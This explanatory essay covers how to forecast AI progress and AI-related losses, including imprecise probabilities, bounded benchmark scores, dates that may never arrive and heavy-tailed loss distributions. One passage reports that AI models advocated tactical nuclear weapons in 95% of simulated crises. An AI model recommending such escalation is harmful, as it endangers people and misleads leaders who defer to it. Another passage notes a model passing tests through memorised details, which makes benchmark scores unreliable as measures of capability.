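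The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies three quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the estimated loss would be lower by a factor of 37. For ransomware, the human experts' estimate of the increase in losses was more than ten times the language model's in some comparisons. The simulated experts also differed less from one another and, unlike the human experts, did not become steadily less certain as the AI became more capable. The intervals for the other eight attack types are therefore probably too narrow, and the estimated losses may be too low.

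In seven of the nine attack types, the mean loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. In the other two it was lower, and the language model's output did include the suggestion that AI tools might hinder some attackers. But the decrease was partly statistical, because the model also tended to give narrower and more symmetric intervals for losses with AI than for losses without it. This lowers the mean even when the best guess stays the same. A PERT from 0 to 20 with its peak at 2 has a mean of 4.7, while one from 0 to 6 with the same peak has a mean of 2.3. Someone comparing means can therefore mistake a narrower interval for a smaller risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and regard them as a starting point for criticism.

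## Declining to give one precise distribution

Deriving a curve from a process, fitting it to quantiles and simulating it from parts all produce a single distribution. Some philosophers, statisticians and risk analysts decline to give one when evidence is thin. They accept probability and wide distributions, but argue that even a very wide density assigns an exact probability to every range of outcomes, and that what anyone knows about future AI doesn't support such precision.

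### The case against a single density

Spurious decimal places are the mildest version of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) raises the question of why the probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. Rounding would fix that, but it would not help a forecaster who can defend 20% and 70% about equally well.

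Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, attributes the difficulty of giving one precise distribution to a mixture of randomness and ignorance. Suppose someone has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Those three suggest a 1/3 chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be anywhere from 1/6, if the unseen faces are all blank, to 4/6, if they all have stars. Lohn argues that uncertainty about catastrophic risks from AI is mostly ignorance, like not knowing what is on the unseen faces. In one analysis, AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but nobody knows how real crises will develop or how far leaders will defer to AI.

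A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. A coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a coin nobody has ever tossed both get a 50% chance of heads. In 1991 the statistician Peter Walley called lack of information the most important source of imprecision, and in 2005 the philosopher James Joyce argued that imprecise beliefs "are the proper response to unspecific evidence". Both thought that even a perfect reasoner, with no limits on calculation, would be imprecise given the same evidence.

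Defenders of sharp (single-valued) probabilities reply that the difference between the coins appears when new evidence arrives. If the forecaster starts with a uniform density over each coin's bias, a head on the next toss moves the probability of heads from 50% to 50.5% for the tested coin and from 50% to 67% for the untested one. This is a good answer about learning, but it doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the tested coin, because only the mean of the density matters for a single bet.

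Daniel Ellsberg described a similar preference in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse, so no single distribution fits both choices. Part of the dispute is whether these choices are reasonable.

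The choice of scale is another problem, and earlier it produced three incompatible probabilities from the same ignorance about a time horizon. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* treats this as a contradiction in representing ignorance with a single precise distribution. Someone ignorant of a quantity X should be equally ignorant of 1/X, and shouldn't favour one range of either over another range of the same length. No single density meets this condition for both X and 1/X. The set of all densities does, but it gives any such range a probability of anywhere from 0 to 100%, which makes the forecast uninformative.

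### A band between two CDFs

Imprecise probability replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions, each of which the evidence permits. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. (If no smallest or largest exists, the infimum or supremum takes its place.) The upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen.

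The earlier calculation for the 50% time horizon in November 2027 started from 27 hours in November 2026. It assumed a normal distribution for the growth rate, centred on 3.33 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.67. Another forecaster might keep that standard deviation but see no good reason to prefer any centre between 2 doublings a year, roughly the pace of 2024, and 4. This forecaster's set of distributions would contain one lognormal for each centre, with medians from 108 to 432 hours. A forecaster with the same doubts who gives a single distribution might mix the curves centred on 2, 3 and 4 in equal shares.

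| Horizon in November 2027 | Lower probability | Upper probability | Sharp mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 hours | 57% | 99.9% | 84% |
| Above 200 hours | 9% | 95% | 54% |
| Above 400 hours | 0.2% | 57% | 22% |
| Above 800 hours | practically 0 | 9% | 3% |

On a chart, the slowest and fastest curves form the edges of a band of CDFs. The band's height at 200 hours shows the range of probabilities for that level, and its width at 50% shows the range of medians. Both forecasters are very uncertain about the horizon, but only the second would say that 200 hours is more likely than not.

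The band contains less information than the set of curves. Across the curves in the set, the chance of a horizon between 200 and 400 hours ranges from 9% to 54%. The band's edges alone would also allow oddly shaped curves, for which that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. A forecaster who publishes a band should therefore describe the curves used to draw it.

The ends of the band are judgements too. Raising the slowest centre from 2 to 2.5 doublings a year lifts the lower probability of exceeding 200 hours from 9% to 28%. Supporters of imprecise forecasts accept that the boundary is vague, but argue that a somewhat arbitrary range is still less arbitrary than a single number. In the debate over AI 2027, one supporter suggested that forecasters who can't say why a median should be 40 rather than 50 should include both, but can still exclude values they have reason to reject.

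Lohn proposes getting such ranges from experts by asking how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and, separately, how strong it is that the event won't. The answers, C and N, can add up to less than 1, and the remainder represents ignorance. The proposal is based on Dempster–Shafer theory, in which C is the event's Belief and 1 − N is its Plausibility. For a star on the die, Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6.

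The extra answers could show what experts disagree about. In one study, a group concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn converts the answers to a probability with the formula C/(C + N), where C measures the case for catastrophe and N the case against it. Both groups could have the same C of 0.0005, with an N of 0.0015 for the concerned group and 0.4995 for the sceptics. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe.

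Combining experts' judgments is harder. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If neither has any evidence against it, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If both treat the remainder as evidence against it, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming, and warns that once experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility may no longer bound a probability.

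### Elga's two bets

The best-known objection to imprecise belief is about how to act on it. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines someone who cares only about money and is told in advance about two offers that will come in quick succession.

- Bet A loses $10 if a claim H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

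Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5. A bettor with a single probability p has an expected gain of 15 − 25p dollars from Bet A and 25p − 10 dollars from Bet B. The first is positive when p is below 60% and the second when p is above 40%, so this bettor always has reason to accept at least one.

Let H be the claim that the horizon will exceed 200 hours, with a probability from 9% to 95%. The expected value of Bet A then runs from −$8.80 to $12.70, and that of Bet B from −$7.70 to $13.80, so it seems that a bettor with this range of probabilities may refuse either bet. But someone who refuses both gives up the $5 that accepting both would guarantee, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

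Elga rejects several proposed fixes. The bettor could act on the midpoint of the range, but then evidence too vague to determine a probability would determine exact betting odds. Refusing Bet A could narrow the bettor's belief so that Bet B became acceptable, but by the same logic, putting on a raincoat would be a reason to expect rain. The bettor could also plan to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga objects that someone who was never offered Bet A faces the same choice about Bet B, with the same money at stake, so the two can't be rationally required to choose differently.

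One rule avoids this problem by picking the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* concedes that a bettor with a maximally wide range who follows this rule will accept Bet A, because the bettor foresees that accepting it will lead to accepting Bet B and a sure $5, while refusing it will lead to refusing both. But the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

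Chandler similarly argues that the value of Bet A depends on what the bettor will do about Bet B, so someone told of both offers should not value them separately. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and they defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets.

For forecasts of AI, Elga's argument gives more reason to judge linked decisions together than to publish a sharp density. Together, the bets gain $5 under every curve in the band, and every rule discussed here would accept them as a package. A funder can make the bettor's mistake by rejecting a project that would do good if AI advances quickly and then one that would do good if it advances slowly, when the two together were sure to do some good. The argument also doesn't determine which sharp probability a forecaster should adopt.

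### Learning from evidence and keeping score

A forecaster who starts with a range of 0 to 100% can never learn from evidence. Suppose the evidence is four times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. A starting range of 10% to 90% then becomes 31% to 97%, but a range of 0 to 100% stays the same, because every final probability can be reached from some starting probability. Walley accepted this as a consequence of complete ignorance, but noted that slightly narrower starting ranges can lead to reasonable conclusions. To be useful, a range therefore has to exclude some probabilities before the data arrive.

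New evidence can also widen a range. The philosopher Roger White imagines a fair coin with a claim written on one side and its denial on the other, with the true one always on the heads side. Someone who knows nothing about the claim can't tell which side is heads, but before the toss they give heads a probability of exactly 50%. If the coin lands with the claim face up, it has landed heads only if the claim is true, so the probability of heads now runs from 0 to 100%, like the probability of the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this result on the grounds that people with different sharp opinions about the claim would reasonably come to disagree about the coin. Still, it means that collecting more information can make an imprecise forecast less informative.

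For forecasting sites, the main drawback of imprecise forecasts is that they are hard to score. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score only if they report what they believe. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a theorem that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A site can count how often outcomes fall inside a forecaster's stated ranges, but a forecaster can improve that figure by making the ranges uselessly wide.

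### Robust plans and rough probabilities

A more practical reason to decline is that a precise distribution may not help anyone make a decision. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, contrasts a distribution of likely returns, which someone deciding whether to found a company can use immediately, with forecasts on Metaculus questions such as how many papers on language processing will appear by 2030. Forecasts of the second kind may add to a general picture of AI without informing any choice. Sempere also suspects that forecasters' lists of hypotheses omit the true course of AI, as many observers' lists omitted the rise of large language models. If so, shifting probabilities among the listed hypotheses won't help.

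The physicist who criticised the AI 2027 model had similar doubts, and recommended looking for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and avoiding actions that would do great damage if the forecast proved wrong. One reply was that this advice is hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely the various scenarios are. Others added that doing nothing is also a bet, and that good plans for fast and slow progress can differ so much that a compromise works for neither. For example, someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Sempere warns that replacing forecasts with scenario planning may require even more assumptions about how events will unfold and provide no way to notice that every scenario is wrong.

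A hypothetical decision shows how precise a probability a planner needs. A safety organisation can build quick safeguards, set up a long training programme or do a little of both. The payoffs depend on whether the horizon exceeds 200 hours in November 2027. The last three columns give the expected payoff at the band's lower probability, the sharp mixture's probability and the band's upper probability.

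| Plan | Payoff above 200 hours | Payoff at or below 200 hours | Expected at 9% | Expected at 54% | Expected at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick safeguards | 10 | 2 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| Training programme | 0 | 10 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| A little of both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The sharp forecaster builds the safeguards. A planner who guards against the worst case does a little of both the safeguards and the training programme, although that mixed plan is not the best at any probability. A rule called maximality excludes a plan only if a single alternative is better under every curve, so it leaves all three plans open. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, requires a plan to be the best under at least one curve, so it leaves only the safeguards and the training programme.

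Some altruists fear that the same indecision affects almost everything they do, since the long-run effects of most actions could be good under some curves and bad under others. The forum post *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* accepts Elga's conclusion and so dismisses this worry, which depends on unsharp probabilities. Sharp probabilities do end the indecision, but a forecaster who is forced to name a number learns nothing about the long run by doing so.

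Forethought's *Broad Timelines* presents another way to plan, using one very wide distribution over dates. Its milestone is the point after which existing plans are likely to be disrupted, which ties the forecast to a decision. For the organisation in the example, a single wide distribution and a band would lead to the same plan whenever the whole band lies on one side of 44%, the probability at which the safeguards and the training programme are equally good. The present band straddles that figure. If the organisation could rule out centres below 2.8 doublings a year (doubling times longer than about 4.3 months), the safeguards would be the better choice under every remaining curve, even though the chance of exceeding 200 hours would still range from about 44% to 95%.

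## Scores with a ceiling, dates with a floor

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 88%. Suppose a forecaster who agreed had used a normal distribution with a mean of 88% and a standard deviation of 8 points. The maximum score, 100%, is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the distribution gives a 6.7% chance of an impossible score.

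No such score exists, so the curve has the wrong support for this quantity. Any of the approaches described so far (a derivation, a fitted curve, a simulation or a band of several curves) can produce this mistake if nobody builds in the limit. The total probability has to stay at 1, so the impossible 6.7% must be reassigned to possible scores, and where it goes changes the mean and the upper tail.

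### Four repairs for one forecast

Truncation cuts the curve off at 100% and divides the rest by 0.933, the probability that remains. This raises the density at every possible score by 7%, so most of the probability that was above 100% moves to scores well below it.

A forecaster can instead count every value above 100% as exactly 100%, as a simulation does if its code caps the scores. The resulting distribution combines a smooth curve below 100% with a 6.7% probability of a perfect score.

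A beta distribution already has the right support for scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Its variance is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1), where m is the mean. With a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.08, α + β + 1 is 0.1056/0.0064 = 16.5, so α + β is 15.5. Splitting that in the ratio 88 to 12 gives α ≈ 13.6 and β ≈ 1.9.

The last fix is to apply the normal distribution to the log-odds, or logit, of the score x, which is ln(x/(1 − x)). This is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as x approaches 100%, so the distribution can't pass the ceiling. A centre of 2.20 and a standard deviation of 0.76 in log-odds reproduce the original mean and standard deviation of the score.

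| Curve | Mean | Median | Standard deviation, in points | Below 70% | Above 95% | Above 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original normal | 88.0% | 88.0% | 8.0 | 1.2% | 19% | 10.6% |
| Truncated | 86.9% | 87.3% | 7.0 | 1.3% | 13% | 4.2% |
| Excess moved to 100% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 19% | 10.6% |
| Beta | 88.0% | 89.6% | 8.0 | 3.3% | 20% | 4.5% |
| Normal on log-odds | 88.0% | 90.0% | 8.0 | 3.7% | 16% | 1.3% |

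Truncation lowers the mean by about a point and cuts the chance of a score above 98% by more than half. It is right for someone who has just learned that scores stop at 100%, but the forecaster presumably knew that when choosing 88%. Moving the excess probability to exactly 100% barely changes the mean and leaves the median and the rest of the curve unchanged. However, it implies a one-in-fifteen chance that a model solves all 500 problems. That may be reasonable for a short test, or if ability is likely to grow well past what the test can measure.

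The beta and the log-odds curve keep the mean and standard deviation by raising the median and lengthening the lower tail. The two curves differ most just below the ceiling. Close to 100%, each halving of the remaining distance divides the chance of a score at least that close by about 3.6 under this beta. Under the log-odds curve the divisor keeps growing, so a near-perfect score is much less likely than under the beta.

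All of this assumes that the forecaster meant 88% as a mean. If it was a median, the log-odds curve should be centred on 88%, and with the same spread in log-odds its mean would be 85.8%. This ambiguity is easy to miss with a symmetrical curve because its mean and median are equal.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives some support for using the log-odds scale. It predicts scores with the formula y = σ(ax + b), where x measures a model's capability and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a normal error in capability becomes a normal error in the log-odds of the score. Equal steps in capability produce smaller gains as the score nears the ceiling. For example, a step of 1 in log-odds raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%.

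Epoch AI uses the same curve for individual questions in its combined mathematics index, with a separate difficulty for each question. A whole test mixes difficulties, so its score need not follow the curve exactly. Suppose half the questions have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 4. Raising ability from 2 to 4 takes the average score from 50% to 74%, a gain of 1.05 in log-odds. Raising it from 4 to 6 takes the score to 94%, a gain of 1.69. A forecaster who extrapolated the first gain would predict only 89%. The log-odds scale is a good default for a score near its ceiling, but a test with two groups of questions like these needs a separate forecast for each group.

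### Less room near the ceiling

Limits on a score also restrict how uncertain a forecast of it can be. If a score x lies between 0 and 1 and has mean m, then x² is never larger than x, so the mean of x² is at most m. The variance is the mean of x² minus m², so it can't exceed m(1 − m). For a mean of 88%, the standard deviation can be at most 32.5 percentage points, and it reaches that maximum only if the forecaster assigns 88% probability to a perfect score and 12% to a zero.

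Curves with a single hump can spread far less. A beta distribution has a hump inside its range only if both parameters exceed 1, which limits its standard deviation to 10.6 points when the mean is 88% and to 4.8 points when the mean is 95%. A wider beta with the same mean peaks at the ceiling. A narrow interval near the ceiling is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than an equally narrow one around 50%.

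The ceiling eventually forces the distribution to be lopsided. A symmetrical curve centred on 95% has to fit between 90% and 100%, because anything below 90% would need a mirror image above 100%. *Bounded distributions place limits on skewness and larger moments* (Meer and Weeks, 2023) proves a general limit on skewness, the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. If the mean is a distance d below the ceiling and the standard deviation is s, the skewness is at most d/s − s/d. Once s exceeds d, the skewness must therefore be negative, which means a longer lower tail.

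For the forecast of 88%, d is 12 and s is 8, so the upper limit on skewness is +0.83 and the ceiling doesn't require a longer lower tail. The beta distribution still has one, with a skewness of about −1.1. If the mean were 95% and the standard deviation 6 points, any valid curve would have a skewness of −0.37 or lower.

Two Metaculus forecasts have ranges that are lopsided in percentage points but closer to symmetric in log-odds. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) lists them as related questions, both about the best AI score on a reading test called QuALITY. The forecast for 2030 is 96.9%, with a range from 92.6% to 98.8%. The range extends 4.3 points below the forecast and only 1.9 above it, but in log-odds the distances are 0.92 and 0.97. The forecast for 2040 is 99.1%, with a range from 96.3% to 99.7%. The lower side of that range is nearly five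 times as long as the upper side in points, but only 1.3 times as long in log-odds.

The same problem affects error bars on scores that have already been measured. Under the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), a model that solves 19 of 20 problems has a 95% interval from 85% to 105%, and a model that solves all 20 has an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, on which the formula relies.)

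Bowyer and colleagues recommend, among other methods, a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures, which follows from a uniform starting belief about the model's true accuracy. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it gives a 95% interval from 76% to 99%, and for 20 out of 20, it gives 84% to 99.9%. The usual formula still gives slightly too narrow intervals on larger tests. In simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

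### Limits other than 0 and 100%

Many forecasting questions ask for the best score so far, which can't fall below the existing record. Murphy and colleagues asked for the best FrontierMath score by 2030 when the record was 19%, and they raised any lower forecast to 19%. Moving the excess probability to the bound is appropriate here because the best score stays at exactly 19% if no new model beats the record.

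The repair works only if the respondent understood the question. Someone who gave quartiles of 10%, 25% and 40% may have been forecasting a typical model rather than the best one. All three answers would then be too low, and raising the first to 19% would leave the other two uncorrected. The fitted curve needs the same floor, because a beta distribution from 0 to 100% would put some probability below the record. The repair had little effect on the panel's results, because all the checks together changed or removed less than 1% of forecasts.

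A record score can also be an unreliable floor. In OpenAI's own tests, its o3 model scored about 25% on FrontierMath, but in Epoch AI's tests the same model scored no more than 18.7%. A forecaster who used OpenAI's figure as the floor for a question to be resolved by Epoch AI would have ruled out scores that were still possible.

Ceilings can change as well, because some test problems contain errors. When Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 how much of FrontierMath was within reach, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If all those flags were right and the errors made the problems impossible to pass, the highest possible score would have been about 67%. The following month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath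 Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the old set. A forecast of "the FrontierMath score" therefore has to specify the version, because the old record and ceiling don't apply to the new one.

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it can be to locate a ceiling. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out. If no model could solve those 82, the maximum score would be 83.6%.

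But 83.6% can't be a hard limit, because the models Epoch AI has run on the test have together solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had judged almost impossible. On one of these, the model's reasoning mentioned an unstated detail that the test required, apparently memorised from public release notes. A model that has memorised such details can therefore score above the limit that faulty tests would otherwise impose.

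A forecaster can represent this doubt with a mixture of several possible ceilings, such as 84%, 90% and 100%. Someone who comes to believe in a 90% ceiling has to lower the mean or become much more certain, rather than simply trim the original curve. The normal distribution in the example puts 40% of its probability above 90%, and a one-humped beta distribution from 0 to 90% with a mean of 88% has a standard deviation of at most 2 points. A record narrows the range from below. With a lower limit a, an upper limit b and a mean m, the variance is at most (b − m)(m − a). For a record of 80.9%, a ceiling of 90% and a mean of 85%, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 4.5 points.

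Normalised scores can make a benchmark's ceiling hard to see. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of a strong human solution, and neither shows how high a score can go. The ceiling of 1.82 that some survey respondents exceeded is the average of Epoch AI's maxima for the seven problems, which are 1.25, 1.36, 1.48, 1.80, 1.81, 2.51 and 2.53. That ceiling is uncertain, since *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* puts it at around 2.0.

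The final result for 2025 came from a model tested on only five of the seven problems. Depending on which five, the maximum average could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03. Moving the impossible forecasts down to 1.82 would imply that those respondents expected perfect performance on every problem, which they probably never did. It would be better to tell them the limit and ask again.

### Dates and the chance of never

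A forecast of a future date has a floor at today. A normal distribution centred three years from now, with a standard deviation of two years, gives a 6.7% chance that the event has already happened. This is the same mistake as in the test-score example, but at the lower bound instead of the upper one. Moving that probability to the bound would mean a 6.7% chance that the event happens today.

Truncation suits dates better than scores. Each day without the event rules out one more date, and a forecaster who learns nothing else should scale up the probability of the remaining dates, which is what truncation does. In this example, it raises the mean wait from 3 years to about 3.3. Someone making a new forecast can avoid the need for truncation by choosing a distribution for the wait that allows only positive values, such as a lognormal.

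Dates may have no ceiling, because the event may never happen. The CDF then levels off below 1. This occurs when the hazard falls fast enough that the accumulated hazard introduced earlier, −ln(1 − F), approaches a finite total H. The chance that the event never happens is then e^(−H), so a 20% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.6. A forecaster might expect the hazard to fall this way for a capability that depends on a burst of investment, because if the burst ends without success, the chance of success in each later year could shrink towards zero.

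The probability that an event will never happen grows as time passes without it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for artificial general intelligence, 40% of the probability falls before 2050 and 40% between 2050 and 2100, which leaves a 20% chance that the panel will not recognise such a system before 2100. If 2050 arrives without one and nothing else has changed the forecast, that 20% becomes 20/(20 + 40), or 33%. In the same figures, 60% of the probability falls before 2065, which leaves 20% between 2065 and 2100. If 2065 also passes without the event, the chance of "never" becomes 20/(20 + 20), or 50%. A forecaster who assigns no probability to "never" can only move the expected date later.

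A forecast that gives some probability to "never" has no mean date, because "never" can't be averaged with dates. Treating it as infinitely late makes the mean infinite, however small the probability of "never" is. A forecaster can instead give the mean date on the condition that the event happens, but this can mislead. Suppose Ann is sure that a capability will arrive and her mean date is 2060, while Ben gives it a 40% chance of ever arriving, with a mean date of 2040 if it does. Ben's conditional mean is 20 years earlier than Ann's, although he thinks the capability will probably never arrive. He has no median date either, since his CDF never reaches 50%. He can still give the dates by which his probability reaches 10%, 20% and 30%, along with the 40% at which it levels off.

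### Question ranges

Forecasting sites add artificial limits because each question needs a range over which users can draw a curve. Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016) explains that when the site introduced continuous questions, it asked users to spread a fixed amount of probability over a defined range. A closed range suits a percentage score, but for a date it forces users to put all their probability on dates within the range, even if they doubt that the event will happen.

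Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* announced ranges with open ends, which let users assign probability to outcomes outside the range. On a question about supersonic transport, a forecast would earn the same points for any outcome after 2030, and all such outcomes could count as "never". Metaculus expected open upper ends to be common for dates and open lower ends to be very rare.

At first, Metaculus users couldn't directly set the probability outside the range, because the site calculated it from a single logistic curve. This tied the probability of "never" to the spread of the dates. For example, a logistic curve with a median four years from now and 30% of its probability after year ten also puts 36% before today. Combining a narrow curve with a separate probability for "never" would avoid this, and Metaculus planned to allow curves with several peaks.

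If a Metaculus question has an open bound, the site collects no probability density beyond it and scores an outcome there like a yes-or-no question. On a question whose range ends in 2030, an event in 2031 therefore scores the same as one in 2090. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise question writers to choose open bounds if there is even a small chance of an outcome outside the range, but also to avoid very wide ranges. On questions about losses or company values, the outcomes beyond the bound may matter most, but the site's data show only their total probability.

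The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini ran into this problem when he surveyed his readers, asking for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 (Carlini, 2025). He capped one question at $3 trillion. A good number of respondents gave 2030 answers at or above the cap, and he concluded that he should probably have set it higher.

Someone who expected $3 trillion and someone who expected $10 trillion could look identical in his data. The cap doesn't change the median of the respondents' upper limits as long as fewer than half of them reach it, but it makes the mean too low by an unknown amount. It also makes the forecasters hard to judge later. If the true figure were $4 trillion, a respondent whose real interval ran from $1 trillion to $10 trillion would appear to have missed.

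## Heavy tails, averages and estimates of risk

The mean is sensitive to a cap like Carlini's because it depends on how large the largest values are. Suppose a forecaster's median for next year's losses from some kind of AI accident is $10 billion, with a 90% interval from $1 billion to $100 billion. If the forecast is lognormal, its mean is about $27 billion. Another forecaster also uses a lognormal with the same median, but with an interval from $0.1 billion to $1,000 billion. The mean is now about $500 billion. An insurer that charges for the average loss would charge about 19 times as much under the second forecast as under the first.

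### How the tail controls the mean

The mean of a lognormal is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). The ends of the narrow interval are a factor of 10 from the median, and those of the wide interval are a factor of 100, so σ is twice as large for the wide interval and the exponent is four times as large.

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval | $1 billion to $100 billion | $0.1 billion to $1,000 billion |
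| σ | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Median | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Mean | $27 billion | $504 billion |
| Standard deviation | $66 billion | about $25,000 billion |
| Chance that the loss exceeds the mean | 24% | 8% |
| Share of the mean from the worst 1% of outcomes | 18% | 68% |

The worst 5% of outcomes, all above the top of the stated interval, account for 88% of the wide forecast's mean. The forecaster gave only their total probability, so most of the mean depends on the choice of curve. If an analyst keeps the lognormal up to $1,000 billion and puts a power-law tail above it, the mean is about $210 billion with γ = 1.5, about $610 billion with γ = 1.1, and infinite with γ = 1. All these curves have the same median and 90% interval.

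Loss forecasts often have a mean far above the median, as in the ransomware forecast described earlier. The median is a better guide to losses in a typical year, but a budget that has to cover losses over many years must be based on the mean.

### When the average never settles

A lognormal has a finite mean and variance however wide it is, but a power law may have neither. To see why, we can divide losses into ranges that double each time, such as $10 billion to $20 billion, then $20 billion to $40 billion. Under a power law with tail exponent γ, each range is 2^γ times less likely than the one before, but its losses are twice as large, so its contribution to the mean is multiplied by 2^(1−γ). If γ = 2, each range contributes half as much as the last, and the total is finite. If γ = 1, every range contributes the same amount and there are infinitely many ranges, so the mean is infinite.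 The variance depends on squared losses, which quadruple from one range to the next, so it is finite only if γ exceeds 2.

The exponent also affects how accurately a forecaster can estimate the mean loss by averaging past losses. When the variance is finite, four times as much data halves the typical error of the average. When γ is between 1 and 2, the average still approaches the true mean, but more slowly. Halving the error takes about 8 times as much data if γ = 1.5 and 64 times as much if γ = 1.2. The usual standard error is not a reliable measure of the error in this range, because it depends on an estimate of the variance, which is infinite.

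If γ is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average loss does not settle toward a fixed value as observations accumulate. With γ = 0.5, ten times as many observations typically give an average ten times as large, because a longer record tends to contain a larger worst loss. The average therefore depends mostly on the length of the record.

Averages can mislead even when the mean and variance are finite. A 20-year record drawn from the wide forecast has an 82% chance of containing no loss from the worst 1%. Losses in such records average about $160 billion a year, less than a third of the true mean.

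The Expert Survey on Progress in AI shows how a few answers can dominate an average. Adamczewski gives the raw 2023 answers from respondents who gave a number of years until machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Chance of full automation | Median answer | 85th percentile | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 years | 100 years | 508,000 years |
| 50% | 70 years | 200 years | 784,000 years |
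| 90% | 100 years | 500 years | 1,010,000 years |

These are averages across people, not the means of anyone's distribution. If 1,000 people had answered the question about a 10% chance, a single answer of 508 million years could have produced that mean. Other respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their averages are unremarkable. For full automation within 50 years, the mean was 25% and the median 10%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so one person among 1,000 can move the average by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

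A respondent who answers in millions of years may mean "never", and the mean then depends on an arbitrary number, so an analyst has good reason to ignore it. Ignoring the mean would be dangerous with a record of losses, because the largest losses may be real and may account for most of the total.

### Reasons to expect heavy tails

A distribution's good fit to ordinary events is little evidence that it also fits extreme ones. *Long Tails*, a lecture from a university course on forecasting, illustrates this with the S&P 500 share index, citing the 2007 book *The Black Swan* by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the best-known critic of using normal distributions for extreme events. The index's daily changes have a standard deviation of 0.84%, and 94% of them are within two standard deviations of zero, close to the 95% that a normal distribution implies. But on 16 March 2020 the index fell by 11.98%, or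 14 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a fall that large would not be expected even once in the age of the universe. Under a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, it would happen about once in 54 years of trading.

The lecture attributes power laws to processes in which large events are more likely to grow than small ones, and gives earthquakes and armed conflicts as examples. Losses from AI could plausibly behave this way if many firms relied on the same faulty model.

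Feedback is another source of heavy tails. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses a formula in which doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 1.2/(1 − f) degrees, where f is the strength of feedbacks such as melting ice. When f is close to 1, small changes in it have large effects. By one estimate, greenhouse gases released by warming soils add 0.067 to f, which turns 7 degrees of warming into 11.5 and 10 degrees into 22.6. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, explains that a normal distribution for f gives warming a power-law tail. The density falls as the inverse square of the warming, so γ = 1 and the mean is infinite. Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research also contain a feedback, so modest uncertainty about its strength could produce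 a long tail in the pace of progress.

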